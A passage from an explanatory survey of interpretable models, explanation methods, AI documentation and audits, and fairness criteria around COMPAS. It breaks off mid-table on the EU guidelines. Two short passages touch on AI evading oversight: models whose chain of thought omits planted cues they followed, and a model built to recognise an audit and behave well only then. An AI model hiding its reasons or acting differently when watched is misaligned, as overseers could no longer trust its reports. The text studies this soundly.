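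### A model that doctors can read and edit

Caruana's team later trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. It adds up separate contributions:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + … + terms for a few pairs of features

Each f is a curve fitted to the data by the training algorithm, and a doctor can view it as a graph. The score is the logarithm of the odds of dying. A total of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% chance of death. A fever above 41.5°C adds about 1 to the score, which would raise that chance to about 23%. An expert repairs the model by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma adds to the risk.

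On this dataset, the readable model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The graphs also exposed faults that the 1990s project had missed. A history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, possibly because such patients get care sooner. According to the abstract of a later AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably learned this too, but nobody checked because the rule-based system had no rule about chest pain. An odd shape in the heart rate graph led the team to discover that staff had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

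Reading a model only helps if the reader can recognise a bad pattern. The asthma rule stood out because any doctor knows that asthma is dangerous, but a false pattern that sounded plausible could have been missed. A model can also be too large to read in full. The same team's model of hospital readmissions had more than 4,000 terms, so they examined only the largest terms for individual patients.

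### Explaining one prediction at a time

Many models already in use are not readable. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a way to explain any model's predictions without looking inside it. Their method, LIME, fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around one input. For a text, it works as follows:

1. Treat the text as a list of words, each of which can be present or absent.
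2. Create thousands of variants by deleting words at random.
3. Run the complicated model on every variant and record its output.
4. Weight each variant by how similar it is to the original text.
5. Pick a small number of words, say ten, and fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the presence or absence of those words.
6. Show the user the words and their weights.

The fit in the fifth step minimises

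the sum over variants z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the complicated model's output, g(z) is the linear model's output and π(z) is the similarity weight. Suppose a model gives a message a 90% probability of being about atheism. Without the word "Posting" the probability is 30%, without "evidence" it is 85%, and without both it is 25%. The linear model that fits all four results gives "Posting" a weight of 0.60 and "evidence" a weight of 0.05, so the prediction rests almost entirely on "Posting". For images, LIME greys out patches of the picture instead of deleting words.

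Ribeiro's team trained a model to sort newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism. It was 94.0% accurate on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. On web pages about the same subjects, the model's accuracy was only 57.3%. A second model, trained after many such words were removed, scored lower on the held-out messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse model, but people without machine learning training who saw explanations from both models usually picked the better one.

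In their best-known experiment, the team deliberately built a bad model. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, with snow behind every wolf and none of the huskies, and it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the model had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students answered questions about the model before and after seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the background.

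| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations helped most students find a fault that fewer than half had noticed from the predictions alone. But the test was easy, because the fault was visible in the pictures and the students had the training to understand its significance. The test also didn't include a sound model for comparison, so explanations may simply make people more suspicious. Later experiments tested whether explanations help people rely on models when they should, and the results were less encouraging.

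### When people need an explanation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) write that some systems do not need explanations, such as those for sorting mail by postal code and avoiding aircraft collisions. They consider explanations unnecessary when errors have no serious consequences, or when researchers have studied a problem so thoroughly that they trust the system despite its imperfections.

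They argue that the need arises when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. A developer can train a model to lower patients' cholesterol, but the real goal is healthier patients, and a treatment that patients stop taking won't achieve it. A lender may want to avoid discrimination without being able to list every form it could take. Uncertainty is different because it can be quantified. For example, engineers can calculate how far off an estimate of a missile's position is likely to be.

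When a metric doesn't capture the whole goal, testing against it isn't enough, and an explanation lets a person check properties that nobody has managed to write down, such as safety or fairness. On this account, explainability is mostly a means of checking other requirements. In the pneumonia case, for example, the model was scored on how well it predicted death, but the hospitals wanted to know who needed admission, and nobody noticed the difference until someone read the rule.

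The purpose also determines what kind of explanation is needed. A rejected loan applicant needs the reasons for one decision. An investigator looking for discrimination needs the general pattern and can spend days studying an explanation, while a doctor at a bedside may have a minute to read one. Lipton had already complained, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), that researchers used "interpretability" as if it were a mathematical term without agreeing on what it meant.

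Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing explanations on people wherever possible, ideally on experts doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Simpler experiments can ask volunteers to predict a model's output from an explanation. The easiest tests involve no people and measure a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree, but a proxy is useful only if someone has already shown that it tracks human understanding.

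### Explain the black box or replace it?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that methods like LIME solve the wrong problem. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. An explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. The imitation cannot be perfect, because a simple model that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. If the two models agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and nobody knows which cases those are.

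An explanation model may give the wrong reasons even if its predictions always match the original model's. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An explanation model could reproduce most of its predictions from race alone and report that a defendant scored high because he is black, although the original model never used race. For image classifiers, a map of the pixels that influenced a prediction doesn't show how the network used them. Rudin prints nearly identical maps for why a photograph shows a Siberian husky and why the same photograph shows a flute.

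Rudin proposes instead using models whose form makes them understandable, such as short lists of rules. She calls it a myth that such models must be less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. That is the usual objection to them, and Breiman's comparison of one decision tree with a hundred seemed to support it. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

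Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest equally well. Having more inputs also makes errors more likely. If staff mistype 1% of the answers at random, about 73% of the forms contain at least one error. Rudin suspects that companies prefer black boxes partly because customers would not pay for a model with only three rules.

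However, Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability* proved within a formal framework that for any simple classifier, there is a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. This doesn't contradict the COMPAS comparison, because the improvement may be too small to notice or too hard to find with the available data. But it means that Rudin's claim depends on the dataset, so a buyer has to check it case by case.

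Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues ran such a check in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). They trained seven kinds of model on two public datasets to predict which Portuguese students would fail and which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. In both cases the best black box was 89% accurate and the best interpretable model 88%. But tax assessors in the housing scenario can inspect only a quarter of the houses, so the more relevant measure for them is the share of the top-ranked quarter that really are expensive. On that measure the best black box scored 85% and the best interpretable model 78%, a difference of about seven in every 100 inspections. For the students, both scored 77% on the same measure.

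The team also tested whether people understood the interpretable models better. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate, and showed each person one black box and one interpretable model. Some of the black boxes came with explanations from SHAP, a method that scores each feature by its average effect on the prediction across combinations of the other features. Participants had to predict the model's output for a new case and name its most important feature. On average, they did no better with the interpretable models, which they also found more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed the top question was the most important, but often it wasn't.

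This weakens the assumption that a model is understandable because it belongs to a certain family. It is less relevant to Rudin's main concern, because participants spent only about ten minutes on the survey and were not asked to find a hidden fault. Guessing what a pneumonia model will predict for an asthmatic is a different skill from noticing that the prediction would be harmful, and doctors who inspect a hospital's model can take longer. Bell and colleagues also admit that the question about the most important feature confused some people.

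### Do explanations match what models compute?

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model actually did, but not every use requires a faithful explanation. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish between explanations that come from the decision process itself and rationalisations that another system constructs afterwards. They consider a plausible rationalisation good enough for a service robot, and sometimes better than the truth, but investigating an accident or showing compliance with a law requires the true reason. Users may be unable to tell which kind they have received.

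The standard test of faithfulness removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this test and the reverse, which keeps only the top features and checks whether the prediction holds. The popular methods LIME and SHAP pass to some degree. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), both beat a random choice of words on 100 examples. On one task, deleting the words that a variant of SHAP ranked highest lowered the model's probability for its answer by 0.66 on average.

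But a text with its main words missing is unlike the training data, so part of the drop may come from the strangeness of the input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this objection to explanation methods that delete parts of the input, including LIME. In the spirit of Rudin, it proposes training language models on such inputs from the start, so that their responses to deletion are informative.

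Stricter tests give weaker results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP's scores for 116 features inside a language model with the measured effect of artificially changing each feature. The correlation between claimed and measured importance was about 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For whether a feature pushed the output up or down, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. A rejected applicant given scores like these might get some indication that income mattered, but not whether it helped or hurt the application.

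Two accepted measures of faithfulness can also rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). A contract that requires "faithful explanations" is therefore too vague unless it names the measure, and the same is true of one that requires a "robust" system.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. To test whether this text reveals the reasons for an answer, researchers plant a cue in the question, such as a hint at one answer, and check whether a model that follows the cue mentions it. Models often don't. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a dispute about what this omission proves, since a model with a limited computing budget may write down only part of its reasoning without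 misrepresenting the rest. Other tests reword the chain of thought or delete parts of it to see whether the answer changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of such tests.

### Documents about the data, the model and the supplier

LIME can show that the wolf model uses snow, but only a record of the 20 training photographs can show why. Sheh and Monteath observed that most work on explanation left out this training history, although an investigator needs it to work out where else the same mistake will occur. From 2018, several research groups proposed standard documents for recording training history.

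Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested in 2018 that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The datasheet would explain why its creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and which uses to avoid. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues then proposed model cards, short documents that state a model's intended uses and break down its test results by group. A model card for the second loan model in the earlier example would have to report the error rates of 5% and 30% alongside the accuracy of 90%.

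Researchers at IBM based the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document used in other industries in which a manufacturer states that a product meets a standard. A FactSheet describes a complete AI service, including its purpose, performance, safety and security. It suits customers who rent a service without seeing the model or its data.

All these documents depend on the honesty and diligence of whoever fills them in. Deborah Raji and colleagues (2020) therefore designed an audit that a separate team inside the company carries out before release. The auditors first review the intended use and the harms it could cause. They then map who builds the system and whom it affects, collect its documentation, including datasheets and model cards, and test the system themselves. Finally, they compare the results with the company's declared principles and draw up a plan for the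 remaining risks.

### Why disclosure is not accountability

A lender could publish a flawless model card for the second loan model and go on using it. Applicants in group B would probably never read the card, and those who did would not learn from it whom to complain to. The lender is accountable only if someone is entitled to demand an answer and to act if the answer is bad. Publishing the card doesn't create that power, though the card would help a regulator who already had it. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* likewise warns against treating explainability as an easy solution for governments.

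An internal audit comes closer to accountability, because it makes specific people responsible for asking questions. But they work for the company they examine, and its managers can overrule them. Outside auditors are more independent, but they need access to the system and a fixed standard to judge it by. Legislators later required some companies to keep logs, which give investigators evidence that wasn't written for publicity.

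Companies that face no such requirement disclose what they choose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, such as whether they reveal the sources of their training data, the energy used in training or how they enforce their usage policies. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report the latest results:

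| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and OpenAI's fell by 14 points. The five large companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had middling scores; they include Google and Anthropic. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid the lowest scores but gain little from earning the highest.

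The rise in 2024 and the fall in 2025 were partly due to changes in the researchers' method. In 2024 they began asking companies to submit reports, which brought out previously unpublished information. In 2025 they replaced many indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), set stricter standards for others. But some of the decline reflects less openness by the companies. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power and energy used for its model, which it had disclosed in 2024.

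No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose scores it reported. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers, a problem that separate test sets were supposed to solve.

### Proving compliance without showing the model

Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. A model can be worth a great deal to a competitor, and its training data may contain medical or financial records. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira et al., 2025) proposes audits based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

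Suppose a lender has to show that it used its approved model to reject an applicant. It first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that fixes the model without disclosing it. Software then rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit. Neural networks also contain steps that don't reduce to simple arithmetic, and for those the proof shows that each input and output appear together in a table computed in advance. The lender proves that it knows a secret w for which

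C(x, w) = y

where C is the circuit, x is the public input, y is the public output and w contains the model's parameters. The circuit can also check that w matches the fingerprint, so the lender can't substitute another model. The regulator verifies the proof without seeing w.

The same technique can cover other stages of development. A system called ZKAudit proves facts about how a company trained a model and on what data, for example to settle a copyright question. Another system lets more than 1,000 participants submit encrypted data from which anyone can verify a fairness measure.

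Full proofs take a lot of computation, so researchers have developed checks that prove only a random sample of a system's outputs. If a lender used an unapproved model for 100 of 10,000 decisions and an auditor checked a random 5%, the chance of missing all 100 would be about 0.6%. If the lender used the unapproved model for only one decision, the auditor would miss it 95% of the time. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs suit audits on demand, where someone questions a particular result, and that sampling suits a continuous stream of requests.

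A proof of this kind verifies only a calculation. It would not detect a model built to recognise an audit and behave well during it, as Volkswagen's engine software did in emissions tests until 2015, because the fingerprint would match. It also does not show that the calculation was the right one to check. The pneumonia researchers could have produced a valid proof of their network's AUC while the network still contained the asthma pattern. Scaramuzza's team therefore treats the proofs as evidence for auditors, who still have to decide whether the proven property satisfies the law.

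## Fairness: equal accuracy and unequal errors (from 2016)

COMPAS, the commercial program that Rudin compared with three simple rules, was also the subject of the best-known dispute about fairness in machine learning. It uses a questionnaire to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida relied on the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016, journalists at a US news organisation compared the scores of 7,214 people there with their arrests over the following two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above 4 as a prediction of a new arrest, because COMPAS labels the lower scores "low" risk. Its counts for the two largest groups give these results:

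| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (share with a new arrest) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share flagged as higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63.0% | 59.1% |

COMPAS was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but it more often overestimated risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. Among defendants with no new arrest, it had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had given low scores to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants.

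Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, pointed to the last row of the table. About six in ten flagged defendants were arrested again, whether they were Black or white, so a flag indicated roughly the same risk in both groups. Other researchers made the same point about individual scores, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed that both statements were approximately true. ProPublica replied that Northpointe was describing the test as its customers, mainly judges, would see it. A judge wants to know how reliable a flag is, while a defendant who would not reoffend wants to know how likely COMPAS is to flag them anyway.

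According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the journalists' dataset mistakenly included too many people with new arrests, which raised the overall rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts the base rates and the last row of the table, but it has little effect on accuracy or on the false positive and false negative rates. The gap in errors and the similarity that Northpointe described were therefore both real.

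### Three criteria for treating groups equally

Demographic parity requires a model to flag, or approve, the same share of each group. US hiring guidelines from 1978 contain a loose version, the four-fifths rule, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) describes this rule as a common cutoff in computer science. COMPAS gave low scores to 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants, a ratio of 63%. New York City later required audits of hiring software to report such ratios. Chouldechova considers demographic parity suitable for jobs and university places but hard to justify for predicting arrests.

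Equal error rates, also called equalised odds, require the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be the same in each group, a condition that COMPAS did not meet. When a system meets it, two people from different groups who go on to behave in the same way face the same chance of a mistake.

Calibration requires a given score to correspond to the same risk in each group. If a model gives 100 men and 100 women a 30% risk, about 30 of each should have the outcome. A simpler version, predictive parity, requires only that the same share of people above the cutoff have the outcome in each group. COMPAS roughly met both standards for race but not for sex. Among people it rated high risk, 47.5% of the women were arrested again within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A judge who read the score the same way for everyone would have overestimated the danger from women.

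### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova showed that COMPAS could not have met both sides' standards. Her argument uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that has a new arrest.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest.
- FPR is the false positive rate.
- FNR is the false negative rate.

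In a group of N people, N × p have a new arrest, and the model correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by N × (1 − p), the number of people without a new arrest, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p differs, FPR has to differ as well. Suppose that PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people:

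| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 210 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 90 |
| People without a new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

A developer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 30% by wrongly flagging 210 people instead of 90. But then only half of the flags in that group would be right, compared with 70% in the first, and the model would no longer satisfy predictive parity. Only a model that never flags anyone wrongly could have both predictive parity and equal false positive rates, because both rates would be zero.

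The same formula shows how much of the COMPAS gap came from the base rates. With the same PPV and FNR as Black defendants, white defendants would have had a false positive rate of about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. Moving the cutoff would not have resolved the conflict, which arises at any cutoff where predictive parity holds.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that state a probability. They wanted the scores to be calibrated in each group. They also wanted people with the outcome to have the same average score in both groups, and people without it to have the same average score in both groups. Call these two averages s₁ and s₀. The average score of a whole group is then

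p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀

Calibration makes this average equal to p, so if 30% of the people in a group have the outcome, the group's average score must be 30%. If two groups have different base rates, the equation has to hold for two values of p, and the only solution is s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, which means the model has to predict every case perfectly.

The theorem has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. With equal base rates, a model could satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, but that score wouldn't show who is at higher risk. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. These results hold however the scores are produced, so they also apply to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

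Neither result shows how large the remaining gaps must be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation for that, which holds for yes-or-no outcomes when the scores are calibrated for the population as a whole:

miscalibration between groups + score gaps between people with the same outcome = mean squared error × (group's share of people with the outcome − group's share of people without it)

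The two terms on the left are weighted averages, and the mean squared error measures how far the scores are from the true outcomes. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. A developer who adjusts a model without changing its mean squared error can only move unfairness from one term to the other. Making the model less accurate increases the total, while halving the error would halve it. But gaps in opposite directions cancel in this sum, so a small total does not guarantee that each gap is small.

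### Choosing a criterion and giving a reason

A requirement that a system "shall be fair" leaves the choice of criterion to whoever builds it. The earlier example loan requirement, that error rates in two groups shall differ by at most two percentage points, is also incomplete because it does not specify which error rate. For COMPAS, accuracy differed between groups by only about three points, but false positive rates differed by 21 points.

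One way to choose is to ask what each error does to the person affected. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, suggest comparing false negative rates when a programme offers help, since the harm lies in missing people who need it. For punishments such as denying bail, they suggest comparing false positive rates. Chouldechova worked out what a gap in false positive rates would mean for sentences. If a flag added 12 months to a sentence, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average

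12 × (44.9% − 23.5%) = about 2.6 months

more than white defendants who would not reoffend. If the same flag led to counselling instead of prison, a wrong flag would do less harm and might even be welcome.

Calibration also matters for fairness, because a lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk would overcharge a group if the scores overstated that group's risk. The lender might reasonably choose calibration and accept unequal error rates, but it should write down why, so that a regulator or an applicant can dispute the reason. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and the formula shows only what a choice rules out.

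### How much accuracy fairness costs

A fairness rule limits which models a developer may use, so the most accurate permitted model can at best match the most accurate model overall. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, describe when the rule lowers accuracy. If the most accurate model makes more errors in one group and nobody can improve its predictions there, the errors can be equalised only by making more of them in the other group.

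The argument does not quantify the loss. Suppose a programme gives its 500 places to the people with the highest predicted need, but reaches too few people in one group. To close the gap, it gives 50 places to people with a 55% chance of needing help instead of people with a 60% chance. It would then reach an expected 2.5 fewer people in need, or 0.5% of its places. If the replacements had only a 20% chance, the expected loss would be 20 people.

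Rodolfa and colleagues measured the loss in four settings. A Kansas county wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail, and the city of San Jose wanted to inspect dangerous housing first. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find 10,000 students likely to drop out. The fourth case used public data on American teachers who raise money online for their classrooms. The researchers compared recall, the share of those in need that the programme reaches, which is 100% minus the false negative rate.

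The original models had large gaps in recall between groups. In Kansas, recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, depending on the period. The largest gap, among students in El Salvador, reached 250%. The team gave each group its own cutoff, chosen on past data so that recall would be equal and the total number of places would stay the same. When they tested the cutoffs on later data, the gaps shrank substantially, and the share of places that went to people in need changed by less than one percentage point in all four settings.

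Rodolfa's team offer two possible reasons for the small loss. The programmes had few places, so many people with high predicted need fell just below the cutoff. The models may also have worked reasonably well for every group. The loss could be larger in a programme that serves most applicants, or with a model that is much worse for one group. The team considered only recall, and mostly one characteristic at a time.

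Sometimes greater accuracy brings greater fairness. Smith's team studied the property values that US counties estimate for taxation, using 26 million sales from 95% of counties. Many counties have little information about each house, so their estimates tend to be too close to the local average. A county might value a $100,000 house at $130,000 and a $900,000 house at $800,000, which makes the owner of the cheaper house pay too much tax. About 98% of counties overtaxed cheaper homes in this way.

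Smith and colleagues built one model for each county with three facts about every house and another with all the facts available. Accuracy and fairness both changed by a statistically significant amount in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. Adding census data about neighbourhoods to the counties' existing estimates produced significant changes in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both measures improved in 229. These counties had plenty of room to improve, and the researchers acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already use the best methods. Greater accuracy can also make the tax less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of expensive homes appeal their valuations four times as often as owners of cheap ones, so appeals mostly correct overvaluations of expensive homes.

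Demographic parity can reduce accuracy much more. When Cofone and Khern-am-nuai adjusted a model of the COMPAS data until it flagged similar shares of each group, its measured accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for others. They define a high-risk outcome as a COMPAS score of six or more, so part of this fall may only reflect less agreement with COMPAS. They also deny that the fall is a real loss, because they consider the data biased.

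How much accuracy a fairer model loses has to be measured, because it depends on the fairness criterion, on how much the existing model could be improved, and on whether the recorded outcomes are correct. A company that says a fairer model would be too inaccurate should have to show figures from its own system.

### Equally accurate models with smaller gaps

A developer may be able to reduce a gap without losing accuracy by choosing a different model. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) uses the term in its title for the existence of equally accurate models that make different predictions or reach the same predictions in different ways. Breiman described this as the Rashomon effect. It affects fairness as well as robustness, as the two loan models in the earlier example show.

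*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) warns that a model picked at random from equally accurate ones may be significantly more discriminatory than the least discriminatory among them. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), developers who make some effort can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model, although finding the least discriminatory one is difficult.

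This matters in US law because of a rule about unintended discrimination, which *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains. A rejected applicant first shows that a lender approves one group less often than another. The lender can answer that its model serves a legitimate purpose, such as predicting default. The applicant can still win by presenting an alternative model that serves the purpose equally well with a smaller gap in approvals.

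A fake alternative is easy to construct. Suppose a court measures accuracy on the lender's old records and the approval gap on its recent applicants. A rule could approve exactly those people in the old records who repaid, and approve every recent applicant. It would have perfect accuracy on the first set and no gap on the second, but the lender could not use it. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to judge whether a proposed model is likely to work on new applicants, and to be more suspicious of complicated models than simple ones. They also prove that finding a model with a smaller gap is NP-hard in general, but argue that this is rarely an obstacle in practice. In some of their experiments, randomly varying a model reduced the gap on new data, sometimes with no loss of performance.

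Sceptics object that such a search might never end, since the next model could always be a little better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stopping rule. A company decides in advance the smallest reduction in the gap that would justify the cost of training another model. After each model, an algorithm calculates an upper limit on the expected improvement from one more, and the company stops when that limit falls below its threshold. On credit and housing data, each additional model after about the sixtieth reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough.

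The rule covers only repeated training, so a company might still find a larger improvement by collecting better data. It also doesn't settle how much expense the law requires companies to accept. The US housing department said in 2020 that companies need not accept "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that some extra cost would not rule out an alternative. Courts usually compare approval rates, so a model could do better on that measure even if its false positive rates were further apart.

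Choosing among models may not be enough. Every unadjusted model that Rodolfa's team tried in Kansas had a significant gap, and they closed it only by giving each group its own cutoff. This explicitly takes a person's group into account, which in the United States can lead to a separate discrimination claim. Choosing a different model can avoid this problem, because the model doesn't need a person's group as an input when it makes a decision.

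Multiplicity also makes individual decisions harder to justify. If a lender rejects an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have approved, the lender cannot justify the rejection by its model's accuracy. Black and colleagues recommend that developers specify and document what they want from a model besides accuracy, so that they can at least give the applicant a reason for choosing that model.

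### Injustice that the criteria miss

All three criteria are applied to the data as given, and critics object that the injustice is often in the data. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups commit an offence, but police arrest 90% of the offenders in one group and 60% in the other. The records will show base rates of 36% and 24%. A model trained on them can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still rate the first group as more dangerous, although its members offend no more often. Equal error rates wouldn't solve the problem, because offenders who escaped arrest are recorded as innocent.

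Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make this objection to COMPAS, disputing a 2017 argument by Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues that meeting common definitions of fairness means giving up some public safety. They argue that if arrest records are biased, it is a mistake to use them to measure this loss, and that a fairer model may predict actual crime better. The COMPAS data can't resolve the disagreement because, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note, reliable figures exist only for who gets arrested, not for who commits crimes. If groups commit crimes at equal rates, demographic parity might correct the error in the records, but if the rates differ, it would introduce a new one.

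The criteria also don't cover how people use a prediction. A county could use a model with equal error rates to detain people it should release, or a judge could follow the model's advice for some defendants and overrule it for others. Rodolfa's team agree that fairness depends on the model, the people who act on its predictions, and the history behind the data.

Defenders of measurement reply that an imperfect measure is still useful. Elzayn and Goldin argue that unfairness comes in degrees, and that a large gap in errors is usually worse than a small one. Since no model can satisfy every criterion, they think designers and regulators should ask how much unfairness of each kind a system causes. Replacing the measurements with human judgement would not avoid the conflict, because Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem also covers human decisions.

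The reply is most convincing when the recorded outcome closely matches what people care about. A sale price is a fairly good record of what a house is worth, so the comparison with tax valuations is strong evidence that owners of cheaper homes pay too much. An arrest is a weaker record of a crime. A fairness requirement should therefore specify the criterion, the permitted gap, the outcome it relies on and any known faults in how that outcome is recorded. In Kansas the recorded outcome was a return to jail, which also depends on policing, but the measurements still showed that the first models would have offered help to a much smaller share of at-risk Black residents than of at-risk white residents.

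## The properties are collected under the name trustworthy AI (from 2018)

Researchers mostly studied robustness, transparency and fairness as separate problems, each with its own tests. But a bank that buys a loan model needs all three, because the model has to stay reliable in a recession, provide reasons for rejections and avoid much higher error rates for one group. By 2018, governments and private groups were drawing up lists of principles that covered several of these concerns. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, mentions efforts in Denmark, Finland, the UK and Germany, and outside the EU in Singapore, Japan, Canada and Dubai. Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the expert group that wrote the EU's own list, thought the many lists were good for debate but confusing for a company that sold across the EU and wanted to know which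 principles to follow.

### The EU's seven requirements

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the expert group in June 2018, with 52 members from a range of professions and interest groups. It asked the members to build on the existing principles and make these usable in practice. A developer can't tell what to build from a principle such as respect for human autonomy. The group also wanted to prevent companies from endorsing voluntary guidelines for publicity without changing their practices.

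More than 500 commenters responded to a December 2018 draft of the guidelines. According to Smuha, some of their views were irreconcilable. They disagreed about whether the guidelines should discuss AI with general, human-like abilities, and about whether the tone was too negative or too optimistic. The group's members were divided in the same way.

The final version appeared in April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. "Robust" has a broader meaning here than in the experiments with altered images. It covers a system's social setting as well as its technology, because AI can cause harm that nobody intended. The ethical part starts from four principles based on human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these the group derived seven requirements:

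| Requirement | What it includes |
|---|---|
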